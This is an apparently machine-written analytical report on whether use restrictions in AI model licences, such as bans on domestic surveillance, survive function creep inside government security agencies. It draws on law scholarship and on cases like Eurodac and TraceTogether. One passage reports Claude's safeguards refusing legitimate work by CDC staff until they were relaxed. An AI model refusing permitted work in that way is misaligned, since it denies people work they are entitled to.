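# Can Use Restrictions on AI Models Survive Function Creep Inside Government Clients?

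## What function creep is, and how it could happen to an AI model

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system into uses beyond the one people accepted it for. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz gives the example of an employer that uses a system to control workers' access to company grounds, then also uses it to track attendance or check whether staff wear face masks. Writers on surveillance and technology law have mostly used the term for databases, cameras and identity systems. The term is now relevant to AI models too, because governments license them for security work. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

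Some of these licences carry use restrictions, which are rules that forbid or limit certain uses of the model. A purpose-bound licence permits a model only for stated purposes, or for anything except stated purposes. An all-lawful-uses clause instead lets the client do whatever the law allows. The US Department of War asked Anthropic for such a clause in autumn 2025. Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions, one of them a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute was in court by the following spring. It raises the practical question of whether a restriction still limits how a model is used once the model is inside a government client (the agency and the contractors acting for it).

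### A disputed concept

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

"Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do. The change must be one of kind, so a database that merely gets larger or faster does not qualify. The change must also be imperceptible, meaning that it passes for more of the same. In Koops's account, someone who complains of function creep is therefore claiming that a seemingly linear series of steps contains a jump, and asking for the debate that the jump should have prompted.

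Koops also uses the missing debate to distinguish creep from innovation. Both give a system new functions. Creep is worrying partly because of the change itself, and partly because the people responsible have not acknowledged it as transformative and therefore as something to discuss. By the same test, it is not creep if a parliament openly proposes to let the police search a tax database, debates the proposal and votes on it, even if the losing side detests the result. Other scholars do not make this distinction. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, called creep an inherent feature of innovation, while granting that it carries risks for privacy.

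Kornweitz makes a more basic objection, that function creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems in general. In Kornweitz's view, face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed", and treating creep as an exception wrongly implies that somebody had the system under control and briefly lost it. Kornweitz has little faith in purpose limitation, the legal principle that an agency may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, because police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override it on grounds of national security. Kornweitz also rejects some legal scholars' proposal to build the limits into the software, and thinks the belief that design can control use is what lets creep happen.

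One of Kornweitz's cases stretches the idea of function creep too far for this report. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data. The danger to the workers was real, but no one had changed what the system did, and licence terms could not have prevented the suspicion.

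Kornweitz and Koops disagree less than they seem to on the main point. Kornweitz describes how often systems change function, while Koops describes what is wrong when they do, and something can be both common and wrong. But Kornweitz's account makes Koops's remedy harder to carry out. Koops recommends that those in charge of a system assess it regularly, discuss possible creep and, where it has occurred, justify the change or limit it. If systems change function constantly, someone has to monitor them constantly. Inside an intelligence agency, it is also unclear who would hold the discussion, or who outside the agency would hear of it.

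### Why a general-purpose model is different

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts such models with task-specific ones, which developers usually have to rebuild from scratch for a new task. A general-purpose model can often take on a new task when the user types a different instruction. At most, it needs fine-tuning, which is extra training that people can do without knowing how the original model was made.

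Older surveillance systems are harder to repurpose than language models. A street camera does not recognise faces until someone buys and installs software for it, and a database of licence plates holds no phone records until someone adds them. Those steps tend to leave a record in a budget or a tender that a legislator or journalist can ask about. The difference is one of degree, since an official can also run a new kind of search on an old database. But an official can change what a language model is used for just by typing a new prompt, without buying anything. Biometric Update's *AI is coming to policing* says, "Single-purpose AI capability is an oxymoron." The article favours police use of AI and argues that the charge of function creep can make legitimate new uses look dishonest.

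### Four routes out of the licence

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency licenses a model to translate and summarise intercepted foreign calls and messages. The licence forbids domestic monitoring, which means tracking or profiling people inside the agency's own country, whether or not current law permits it. This example is invented but realistic. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* set out early terms that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but kept the company's ban on domestic surveillance. The company's announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government* listed tasks such as identifying covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* reports that US Marines at sea have tested generative AI for translating and summarising, though on foreign news rather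 than intercepts.

A model can move beyond its original purpose when the same users give it a new task. For example, an analyst who has been asking for summaries adds a line to the prompt asking the model to list everyone named in the call and say how they know each other. The answers are useful, and colleagues copy the prompt. A month later, one of them asks the model to rank the names by how suspicious they seem. Foreign targets talk to people in the analyst's own country, so some of those names belong to residents there. The staff, the intercepts and the contract haven't changed, but a tool for translation is now used for profiling. Each new prompt could pass for a request for a better summary, which makes this the purest case of creep in Koops's sense.

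Use can also spread to new users. The domestic security service hears about the summaries and asks first for copies, then for its own accounts. On a shared platform, a new user may need only a login. The US Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, for example, moved the Corps's general-purpose AI use onto a single department-wide system, GenAI.mil, and immediately opened it to all Marines, civilians and contractors with government equipment. The Corps announced this openly and for unclassified work, so it is an example of easy access, not of function creep.

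Sweden similarly loosened its limits on the intercepts themselves over eleven years, with a practical reason for each step. Markus Naarttijärvi, whose doctoral thesis dealt with preventive surveillance there, describes the changes in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In 2008 parliament let the country's signals intelligence agency collect from fibre-optic cables that cross the border. After a public outcry, the government promised a firm boundary between military intelligence and law enforcement. The security service and the police could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection. In 2013 both gained the power to direct it, on the condition that they receive nothing that touched on an ongoing criminal investigation. The government came to find that limit impractical too and removed it in 2019, leaving a rule that the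 two agencies must not use the material within criminal investigations.

New data can change the model's function even if nobody alters the prompt. *Function creep and privacy*, a study from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, counts both adding new functions and linking one system's data to another's as function creep. At the invented agency, an engineer connects the model to a second feed, perhaps messages copied from travellers' phones at the border. The instruction is still "translate and summarise", but the messages now involve people at home rather than abroad. The feed may be legal. Anthropic pointed out in a February 2026 public statement that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

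One US agency already uses language models for nearly the same job on domestic material. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in its public inventory of AI uses, Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used commercially available models, supplied through Palantir, since May 2025. They summarise incoming tips in English, whatever the original language, and recommend a case category for each. The models had no additional training on agency data. The department obtained the tool for this purpose, so this is not function creep, but it shows that a model that summarises foreign intercepts could summarise domestic reports without further technical work. The department's AI uses are also increasing. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) put the total at more than 200, up nearly 37 percent since July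 2025.

The remaining route is redefinition, which changes what counts as a permitted use without changing the model, its users or its data. The agency's lawyers might conclude that a call with one foreign end is a foreign intercept wherever the other party lives. Or they might decide that "monitoring" means collecting messages and does not cover analysing messages the agency already holds. The legislature can also redefine terms in a statute the licence relies on. Sweden's 2007 law on preventive surveillance required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific individual would commit serious crimes. Evaluators found that standard hard to meet, and in 2015 it was lowered to a "significant risk", with an even lower standard for people who belonged to a suspect organisation. Vendors redefine purposes too. Anthropic's early exception for foreign intelligence kept the ban on malicious cyber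 operations, but by January 2026 its terms for the Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations.

It is debatable whether redefinition is function creep at all. Naarttijärvi classes changes like the one of 2015 as "safeguard rollbacks", because the aim of the surveillance stays much the same while the protections around it weaken. A law passed after open debate should not count under Koops's definition either, but a public vote does not by itself take a change outside that definition. In Sweden, Naarttijärvi found that after the first step, the government presented each later one as unexceptional by pointing back to an earlier one. Legislators also reused, almost word for word, an old assessment that metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where) was much less sensitive than the content of calls, even as the technology moved from lists of numbers dialled on landlines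 to the minute-by-minute location of mobile phones. Parliament voted in public, but nobody had to admit that what it was voting on had changed in kind.

### Who can see what

A vendor, the company that supplies the model, can hold a client to a restriction in three ways. It can write the restriction into the contract. It can add technical controls to the model or the systems around it that make forbidden uses impossible, harder or at least visible, which is called technical purpose binding. Or it can arrange an audit, in which someone other than the user checks logs or records to see whether actual use follows the rules. How well each of these works depends heavily on whose computers run the model.

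In a vendor-hosted deployment, the vendor runs the model and can see or filter at least some of its use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes such a deployment. The model runs only in the cloud and not on equipment in the field, OpenAI runs its own safety software around it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company argues that this makes its limits more enforceable. This is OpenAI's own account of its contract, and it describes the means of enforcement but gives no example of anyone using them.

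Controls of this sort can stop a user. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The safeguards had blocked legitimate work, and the vendor relaxed them on request. Roughly the same thing would probably happen with a security agency.

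In a client-controlled deployment, the model runs on systems that the client or its contractor controls, and the vendor cannot see how it is used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described how this works for Claude Gov, the version for national security users. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change what the model does. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technologically. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). A company in litigation has reasons to understate its powers, but the government, which had first based its case on the idea that Anthropic kept a back door, later backed away from that claim. The vendor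 can still rely on the model's training, which stays with the model wherever it is deployed. The client holds the other important information, including who logs in and which feeds the model reads.

Hosting the model only partly solves the vendor's problem. If the vendor of the translation model read every prompt, it would notice analysts asking for ranked lists of suspects, and it might notice a batch of new accounts. It could easily miss the new feed, because a transcript of two people speaking Arabic looks much the same whether they live in Aleppo or Detroit. It also wouldn't learn about the lawyers' new reading of "foreign intercept", which exists only in a memorandum at the agency.

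### What survival would mean

A restriction counts as having survived only if the client at some point had both the means and a reason to violate it. The client must then have either refrained, or violated it and been stopped by someone who found out and had the power to intervene. The restriction must also still forbid what it forbade when the contract was signed. If the agency now reads "domestic monitoring" so narrowly that it excludes profiling a resident from old intercepts, the restriction has not survived, even though the clause is still in the contract.

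This test is demanding, and some of its results may seem odd. A vendor that agrees to delete a restriction in a renegotiation has lost it, but not through function creep. An all-lawful-uses clause cannot fail through lawful domestic monitoring, because it never forbade it. And if a client drops a vendor over a restriction and buys a rival's model without one, the restriction held for the first model, though the people it was supposed to protect may be no better off.

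A lack of reported violations is some evidence that a client is following a use restriction when the vendor hosts the model and has working logs. It is almost no evidence when the client controls the deployment, because the vendor would hear just as little if the agency had been profiling residents for years.

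## Why limits on purpose might hold or fail in theory

A purpose-bound licence binds only the client that signed it. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose a law that would bind everyone who later obtains the model. It would extend purpose limitation, which now covers personal data, to trained models.

They imagine a research group at a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from patients' voices. The patients volunteer recordings and medical records, which the group anonymises, because they want psychiatric care to improve. An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on calls to its telephone hotline, looking for applicants with a disposition to depression. Or the company gets hold of the anonymised recordings and trains a model of its own. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier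 offer one definition against each of these moves:

- **Purpose limitation for models:** an actor may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data.
- **Purpose limitation for training datasets:** an actor may train a model on a dataset only if it can prove the purposes for which someone originally collected the data, and only if the training and use of the model follow those purposes.

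The rule for models would stop the insurer from using the hospital's model, even as one component of a larger risk calculation that never displays a diagnosis. The rule for datasets requires whoever trains a model to trace the data's source and original purpose, however often the data has changed hands. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this duty "backward accountability" and place it on the trainer because neither the patients nor the insurance applicants could trace that history themselves.

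The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the purposes data can be used for, but only if the data is personal. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the limit ends once the hospital anonymises the recordings, and that it usually doesn't cover the numbers that make up a trained model either. The GDPR applies again when the insurer scores an individual applicant. By then no one has to keep to the purpose the patients agreed to, and an applicant who refuses consent will probably not get the insurance.

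European regulators have since weakened part of this argument. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It counts a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. France's regulator, CNIL (2025), takes this to mean that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they memorise training data. Hamburg's regulator had earlier concluded that large language models store no personal data, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*.

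However, the board did not close the gap. Its opinion left out the compatibility of purposes, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The harm that worries Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also does not depend on whether the model is anonymous. The insurer can hurt applicants whose voices were never in the training data, just as an intelligence agency can profile residents whose data was never used to train its model.

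### When a model has no single purpose

The voice model does one task, so its purpose is easy to state. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains that developers of such models start from a task and train on examples of correct answers to it. A large language model is trained on recipes, court filings, forum posts and a vast number of other texts that people wrote for their own reasons. A strict reading of the rule for models would forbid nearly every use of a large language model, such as translating intercepts for an agency, because people didn't write those texts for that use, while a loose reading would forbid almost nothing.

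CNIL's guidance says that the stated purpose of a general-purpose system must name the type of system and list the capabilities its developer can reasonably foresee. Under this guidance, "development of a generative AI model" is too vague, but a large language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and classify text is specific enough. This may be enough to tell people what their data will help to build, but it would not restrain a security agency, because translating intercepts and ranking residents by suspicion both fall within those capabilities. The regulator also wants developers to remind users that they must define the purpose of their own deployment as precisely as possible.

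For a general-purpose model, then, the purpose has to come from the deployment. Parts of the proposal still apply. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would make developers assess possible reuses in advance, including unintended ones, and register in a public database any model that allows high-risk reuse. A supervisory authority could refuse open publication and require "hosted access", a legally imposed form of vendor hosting in which the developer keeps the model and lets only suitable users access it. Backward accountability would also matter if an agency fine-tuned a model on its intercepts. The tuned copy would be limited to the purpose for which the agency had collected the intercepts, so the agency could not simply hand it to the police.

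Some lawyers think purpose limitation cannot survive data-hungry technology in any form. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins wrote in 2016 that it would have to be abandoned. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) rejects that view and argues that many systems could work with much less data than they use. It identifies more practical obstacles, including a lack of concrete guidance, the cost of removing data from a trained model, and weak enforcement.

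### Permitted uses or forbidden uses

A licence can either list the permitted uses and forbid all others, or list the forbidden uses and permit all others. The choice affects what an auditor can prove. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) showed this for privacy rules, which they divide into "only-for" and "not-for" rules.

In their example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends it for further analysis to a private practice that the physician also owns. The rules allow this only for treatment. In their model, the X-ray reveals the problem nine times out of ten, and sending it on is then pointless. If the log shows that the physician sent on an X-ray that had revealed the problem, the auditor has proved a breach, because no sensible treatment plan includes that step. If the X-ray was unclear, a physician would have sent it on whether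 the motive was treatment or profit, so the auditor cannot tell from the log which it was.

Let L be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and let B(p) be the set of everything a person planning rationally for purpose p might do. If a rule permits only p, the auditor can prove a breach by showing that L and B(p) have nothing in common (L ∩ B(p) = ∅). If a rule forbids purpose q, showing that L ∩ B(q) = ∅ proves compliance. If the sets overlap, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the rule was broken. A log can therefore prove a breach of a rule that permits only one purpose, but not of a rule that forbids one.

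Suppose the log at the invented intelligence agency shows that an analyst used the model to rank residents by how suspicious they seem. If the licence permits only translation and summary, this is a breach, because neither task requires ranking people. Under a licence that permits everything except domestic monitoring, the analyst can say the ranking was part of an inquiry into a foreign network, and no one can disprove that from the log.

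A list of permitted uses also fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones. Staff complain when a legitimate use is missing from the permitted list, and the vendor can add it. But if a forbidden list omits a harmful use, the client can go ahead with it, and nobody inside has a reason to complain.

But a list of permitted uses restricts little if even one entry is broad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a closed list in India's data protection law of the situations in which an organisation may use personal data without consent. The list includes medical emergencies and state functions performed in the interest of sovereignty and security. The second entry could cover most of what a security agency does. "Foreign intelligence analysis" is narrower but has the same problem, since ranking suspects is a form of analysis.

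Vendors still commonly use lists of forbidden uses, probably because customers value a general-purpose model partly for uses that nobody has thought of yet. The model licence in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adopts Meta's list for Llama 4 as a good match for industry standards, and lets the licensor terminate at once for a material breach. Small differences in wording matter. OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow legal monitoring, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* acknowledged that exceptions in the policy's law enforcement section had also sometimes made it hard to tell which uses the company permitted.

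Anthropic's early exception for foreign intelligence analysis combined the two kinds of list, because the company's other bans stayed in force. Anthropic decided which agencies qualified based on their legal powers, safeguards, willingness to keep talking to the company, and democratic oversight. That is a reasonable way to choose clients when a vendor may never be able to prove a breach from logs. But an agency's leadership and oversight can change after the vendor has signed.

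### Four reasons to expect failure

Even a well-drafted restriction may not hold. The case for pessimism about government clients has four premises:

1. Nobody can tell from a single request what the request is for.
2. The client decides what the rule means.
3. The vendor depends on the client and cannot afford to confront it.
4. Secrecy hides breaches from everyone else who might object.

If all four are true, the restriction lasts only as long as the client wants it to.

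**Purpose is invisible in a single request.** Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, ask how anyone could stop a model from writing a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. Similarly, an analyst who types "list everyone named in this call" might be mapping a spy ring or a protest group at home. But an auditor can review a month of prompts, logins and data feeds, which reveal much more than a single prompt, just as the physician's referral was incriminating because of what came before it. Drafters can also write rules that do not mention purpose. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental outputs, or adding controls that treat such outputs as regulated events. An auditor can enforce a ban on producing profiles of residents without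 knowing why the analyst wanted one. This is a good answer to the problem, provided that someone other than the client can see the logs.

**The client interprets the rule.** When a contract allows any lawful use, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", according to Tillipman, who teaches procurement law. Under ordinary US procurement rules, a contractor that disagrees usually has to keep performing and seek a remedy later, typically money. A vendor that runs its own filters is in a better position, because the filters apply its reading of the rule before the agency's lawyers have given theirs. Tillipman accepts that such controls may achieve what contract terms cannot, but asks which would prevail if a filter blocked something the contract allowed. Filters also solve the problem of interpretation only if the client agrees to them, and the Department of War's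 strategy memo of January 2026 directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

**The vendor depends on the client.** A government can do more to a vendor than cancel its contract. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* warned that labelling a company a supply chain risk would probably make other federal agencies drop it too. Vendors also face pressure from competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to expect at least one that would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

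One objection is that the client also depends on the vendor, but this seems to give the vendor little leverage. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to rely heavily on Claude, and that the administration was ready to use government powers to keep the model if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. A stronger objection is that vendors also depend on their users and employees. After OpenAI announced its deal with the department, users organised a boycott and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI amended its terms within days. The balance also depends on how the government buys AI. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the government most often buys it as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms, and other routes divide rights and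 leverage differently.

**Secrecy hides breaches.** Classification keeps outsiders from learning what an agency does, but the people doing the work still know. Monitoring at any scale needs analysts, engineers and lawyers, and any of them might report a breach to an inspector or a journalist. Edward Snowden, a contractor, went to journalists in 2013 and exposed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The programme had already run for years by then, so such disclosures may lead to punishment for a breach without preventing much of it.

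Three of these premises are weaker when the vendor hosts the model, because it then has logs, applies its own reading of the rule, and may have staff cleared to see secret work. Hosting does much less to reduce dependence, and detecting a breach does not protect residents if the vendor is afraid to act on it.

### When a breach would not pay

A simple deterrence condition combines these considerations. A client that weighs costs against benefits will refrain from a breach when

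chance of detection × chance of enforcement × cost of sanction > benefit of the breach.

The chance of enforcement is the chance that the vendor or a court acts on a detected breach, and the size of the sanction is what the client would lose if they did. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Deployment | Detection | Enforcement | Sanction | Expected cost | Benefit | Deterred? |
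|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Vendor-hosted, vendor afraid to act | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Client-controlled | 0.05 | 0.4 | 100 | 2 | 10 | No |

In the client-controlled case, a vendor more willing to enforce the limits would still not deter misuse. Even if enforcement were certain, the expected penalty would rise only to 5. Deterrence would then require a sanction above 500 or a chance of detection above one in four. An audit with real access to the client's logs might make detection that likely.

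An enforcement chance of 0.4 is probably too high. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that AI developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against users who broke their terms. They suspect that the terms have a weak legal basis, because copyright probably does not protect most model weights and outputs, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing. A negotiated contract with a government has a stronger legal basis than terms that a user clicks through. But the penalty may also be smaller than it looks, since a client that can switch to a rival's model loses little when a vendor cuts it off.

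The formula treats the client as one person making a decision. In an agency, the analyst who enters a forbidden prompt gets the convenience, but the penalty, losing the model, falls on the agency. A penalty large enough to deter the director may therefore not deter the analyst. Function creep can also happen without anyone deciding to break a rule, in which case nobody compares the benefit with the penalty.

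The formula also omits officials who obey rules because they are rules. For them, a written restriction matters even when the chance of detection is zero. An agency lawyer can cite it, and an analyst can point to it when refusing a supervisor's request. A restriction might therefore hold in a client-controlled deployment where the formula predicts failure. But these officials follow a rule as their lawyers interpret it. If the lawyers redefine "monitoring" to exclude profiling, the officials can start profiling residents in good faith.

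## Documented cases of government systems outgrowing their purpose

Security agencies have not used language models long enough to leave much of a record, but older government systems have one. This section covers five: an EU fingerprint database, the surveillance powers of British local councils, Singapore's Covid contact-tracing app, the US border agency's drones and the US census. The limits on their use ranged from a minister's spoken promise to a statute with prison terms.

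### Limits that lawmakers rewrote

Eurodac is a central database of fingerprints from people who seek asylum in Europe. A match shows that an applicant has already claimed asylum in another country, which helps governments decide which of them must examine the claim under the Dublin Convention. Eurodac's founding law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (Council of the European Union, 2000), let governments process the prints in the database "only for the purposes" of that task and called on member states to penalise any other use. But each country could still put the prints it had taken itself into its own databases.

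The database opened in 2003. In November 2005 the European Commission suggested that internal security authorities' lack of access was a shortcoming, and in September 2009 it proposed letting police search the prints in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2010), the EU's privacy watchdog, had "serious doubts" that this was legitimate. Asylum seekers as a group were not suspected of anything, and the Commission had not shown a link between them and serious crime. Police forces had only just gained the right to search one another's fingerprint databases, and nobody had yet evaluated whether that was enough. The supervisor added that writing a new purpose into the law did not make the purpose acceptable. Governments would still collect the prints to handle asylum claims, so police access was an exception to that purpose.

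When the Commission again proposed giving police access to Eurodac in 2012, Peter Hustinx, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that asylum seekers would be treated unequally, because police could identify them from a crime-scene fingerprint but had no similar database for the rest of the population. He argued in *EURODAC* (2012) that governments were not entitled to put the prints to a new use that could seriously harm people simply because they already held the prints. Legislators still approved police access in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), which replaced the original law in July 2015, twelve years after the database opened.

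Under the latest version of the law, published on EUR-Lex, police must normally search their own and other countries' fingerprint databases before they search Eurodac. A separate verifying authority, which may be part of the same organisation, must also check each request. Police have used Eurodac sparingly so far. eu-LISA, the agency that runs it, counted 1,103 law enforcement searches in 2025, less than 0.1 percent of Eurodac's traffic. But the database's purpose has kept growing. The 2024 law added the control of irregular immigration, and the system that eu-LISA launched in June 2026 also handles facial images and connects to a shared EU identity database.

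Singapore's limit failed much sooner, because it had never been law. TraceTogether, a phone app and later also a token, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. If someone caught Covid-19, health officials used the record to find that person's contacts. In June 2020, the minister in charge told parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*). Seven months later, a junior minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The country's Criminal Procedure Code let them demand any data, with no exemption for the app.

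According to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, this began in October 2020, when a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was certain that the data would not be used in murder cases. His staff checked and found that the code applied and that the police had already made one request. Ministers were still debating an exemption when a member of parliament filed a formal question in December. Balakrishnan said he had not read the relevant section of the code. He also said there would have been no controversy if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" to his promise in June. He was probably right, but those words would have brought the promise close to an all-lawful-uses clause.

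Singapore's government admitted its error in a statement from its digital affairs ministry, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), and put an urgent bill to parliament within a month. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) allowed the police to use contact tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism, kidnapping and offences that cause death. This limit overrode any other law. An official or contractor who used the data for anything else faced up to two years in prison, and ministers could not extend the list by decree. The bill required the government to delete the data once it no longer needed the system against Covid-19.

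This law narrowed the access to the data that the police already had, though it protected the public less than Balakrishnan had promised. It seems to have worked. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reported that the government had shut the system down and deleted all the data by February 2024, except for data from a May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Tan (2021) told parliament in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the police had requested data only for this case up to February 2021, and that they had learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

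Few users left over the broken promise. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined. Critics inside and outside parliament probably did more to bring about the new law than any loss of users.

### Limits that officials stretched

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 let British councils watch people covertly only if this was necessary to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder, but councils' own officials decided whether a case qualified. In February 2008, Poole Borough Council used the power to find out whether a family lived in the catchment area of a popular primary school. The council's head of children's services requested the surveillance, and its head of legal services approved it the same day.

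The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010) describes how an education officer drove past the family's two properties every day for three weeks, sometimes watched from a parked car, and once followed the mother and children along ten roads to a school. The officer decided that the family lived outside the area. After weighing all its evidence, the council concluded that they had lived inside it on the relevant date and gave the child the place.

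The tribunal rejected the council's argument that it had been detecting crime because a false address might have been fraud. The form listed national security among the grounds but named no specific crime. Officials had put three children aged between three and ten under surveillance without suspecting them of anything. They also watched the family in February to learn where it had been living on 11 January. The tribunal found that the council's purpose had been to check an address and, if it was false, to withhold a school place. Its reasoning resembles the test that Tschantz, Datta and Wing proposed for logs, under which a breach is provable when the conduct makes little sense as a way of pursuing the permitted purpose.

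Poole had made two other catchment checks under the Act, according to The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying*. In *RIPA investigated*, the barrister Anya Proops recounts that another council hid a microchip in a resident's bin to show that it was put out on the wrong days, and that officials used secret cameras to catch dog fouling. Some of these uses may have been lawful, since the Act did not require the crime to be serious.

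The Poole case became public because the council told the parents about the surveillance at a meeting two weeks after it ended, and the mother went to the press and the tribunal. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported that the council apologised after losing and said it would no longer use the Act for school places. But the tribunal had deliberately confined its finding to the facts of the case, and the UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that other councils might still do the same. Parliament later tightened the law. Since November 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for such surveillance and, with a few exceptions, must suspect an offence that carries a possible sentence of six months or more.

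The limits on US border drones were even vaguer. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began flying Predator B drones in 2005 and uses them mainly to watch the southern border, according to Flying's *CBP Deploys Predator Drones, Black Hawks to Surveil Downtown LA*. POGO, a watchdog group, recounts that CBP later confirmed flying one over the 2016 and 2017 protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. In May 2020, CBP sent a drone from North Dakota to circle Minneapolis during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It told reporters that federal law enforcement partners, which it did not name, had asked for live video. DroneDJ (2020) noted that CBP often lends its drones to other parts of government. Gizmodo reported that the agency's drones had clearance to fly within 100 miles of the border and that the drone circled Minneapolis entirely outside that zone.

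Lending drones had become routine by the time of the next large protests. Flight logs that reporters obtained through a records request show that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flew drones about 50 times to support Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in the year to March 2025, according to 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*. That June, at least two Predators circled Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. CBP told TWZ, a defence news site, that the drones were supporting ICE and providing "officer safety surveillance", and that it was "not engaged in the surveillance of First Amendment activities", meaning protest and other protected speech. The Department of Homeland Security posted what it called drone footage of rioters during the protests, but palabra, reporting in *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance*,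 could not establish whether a Predator had filmed it.

The agency's denial depends on what it counts as surveillance of a protest. A camera used to protect officers facing a crowd also films the crowd. An agency could likewise say that it uses a model to protect its staff, even if the model's threat assessments end up profiling the people who organise demonstrations.

Each time, outsiders noticed the flights. Hobbyists who track aircraft spotted the drone over Minneapolis. In Los Angeles the aircraft flew without call signs, and observers identified them by listening to air traffic control, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. The agency later confirmed the flights and has continued to lend its drones.

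### The census, broken and then strengthened

The US census is the best candidate for a restriction that held, although it failed badly first. The law governing the 1940 census let the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistics. The bureau could not publish anything that identified a person, and only its sworn staff could read individual returns. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the bureau to give its data to any government agency for use in the war.

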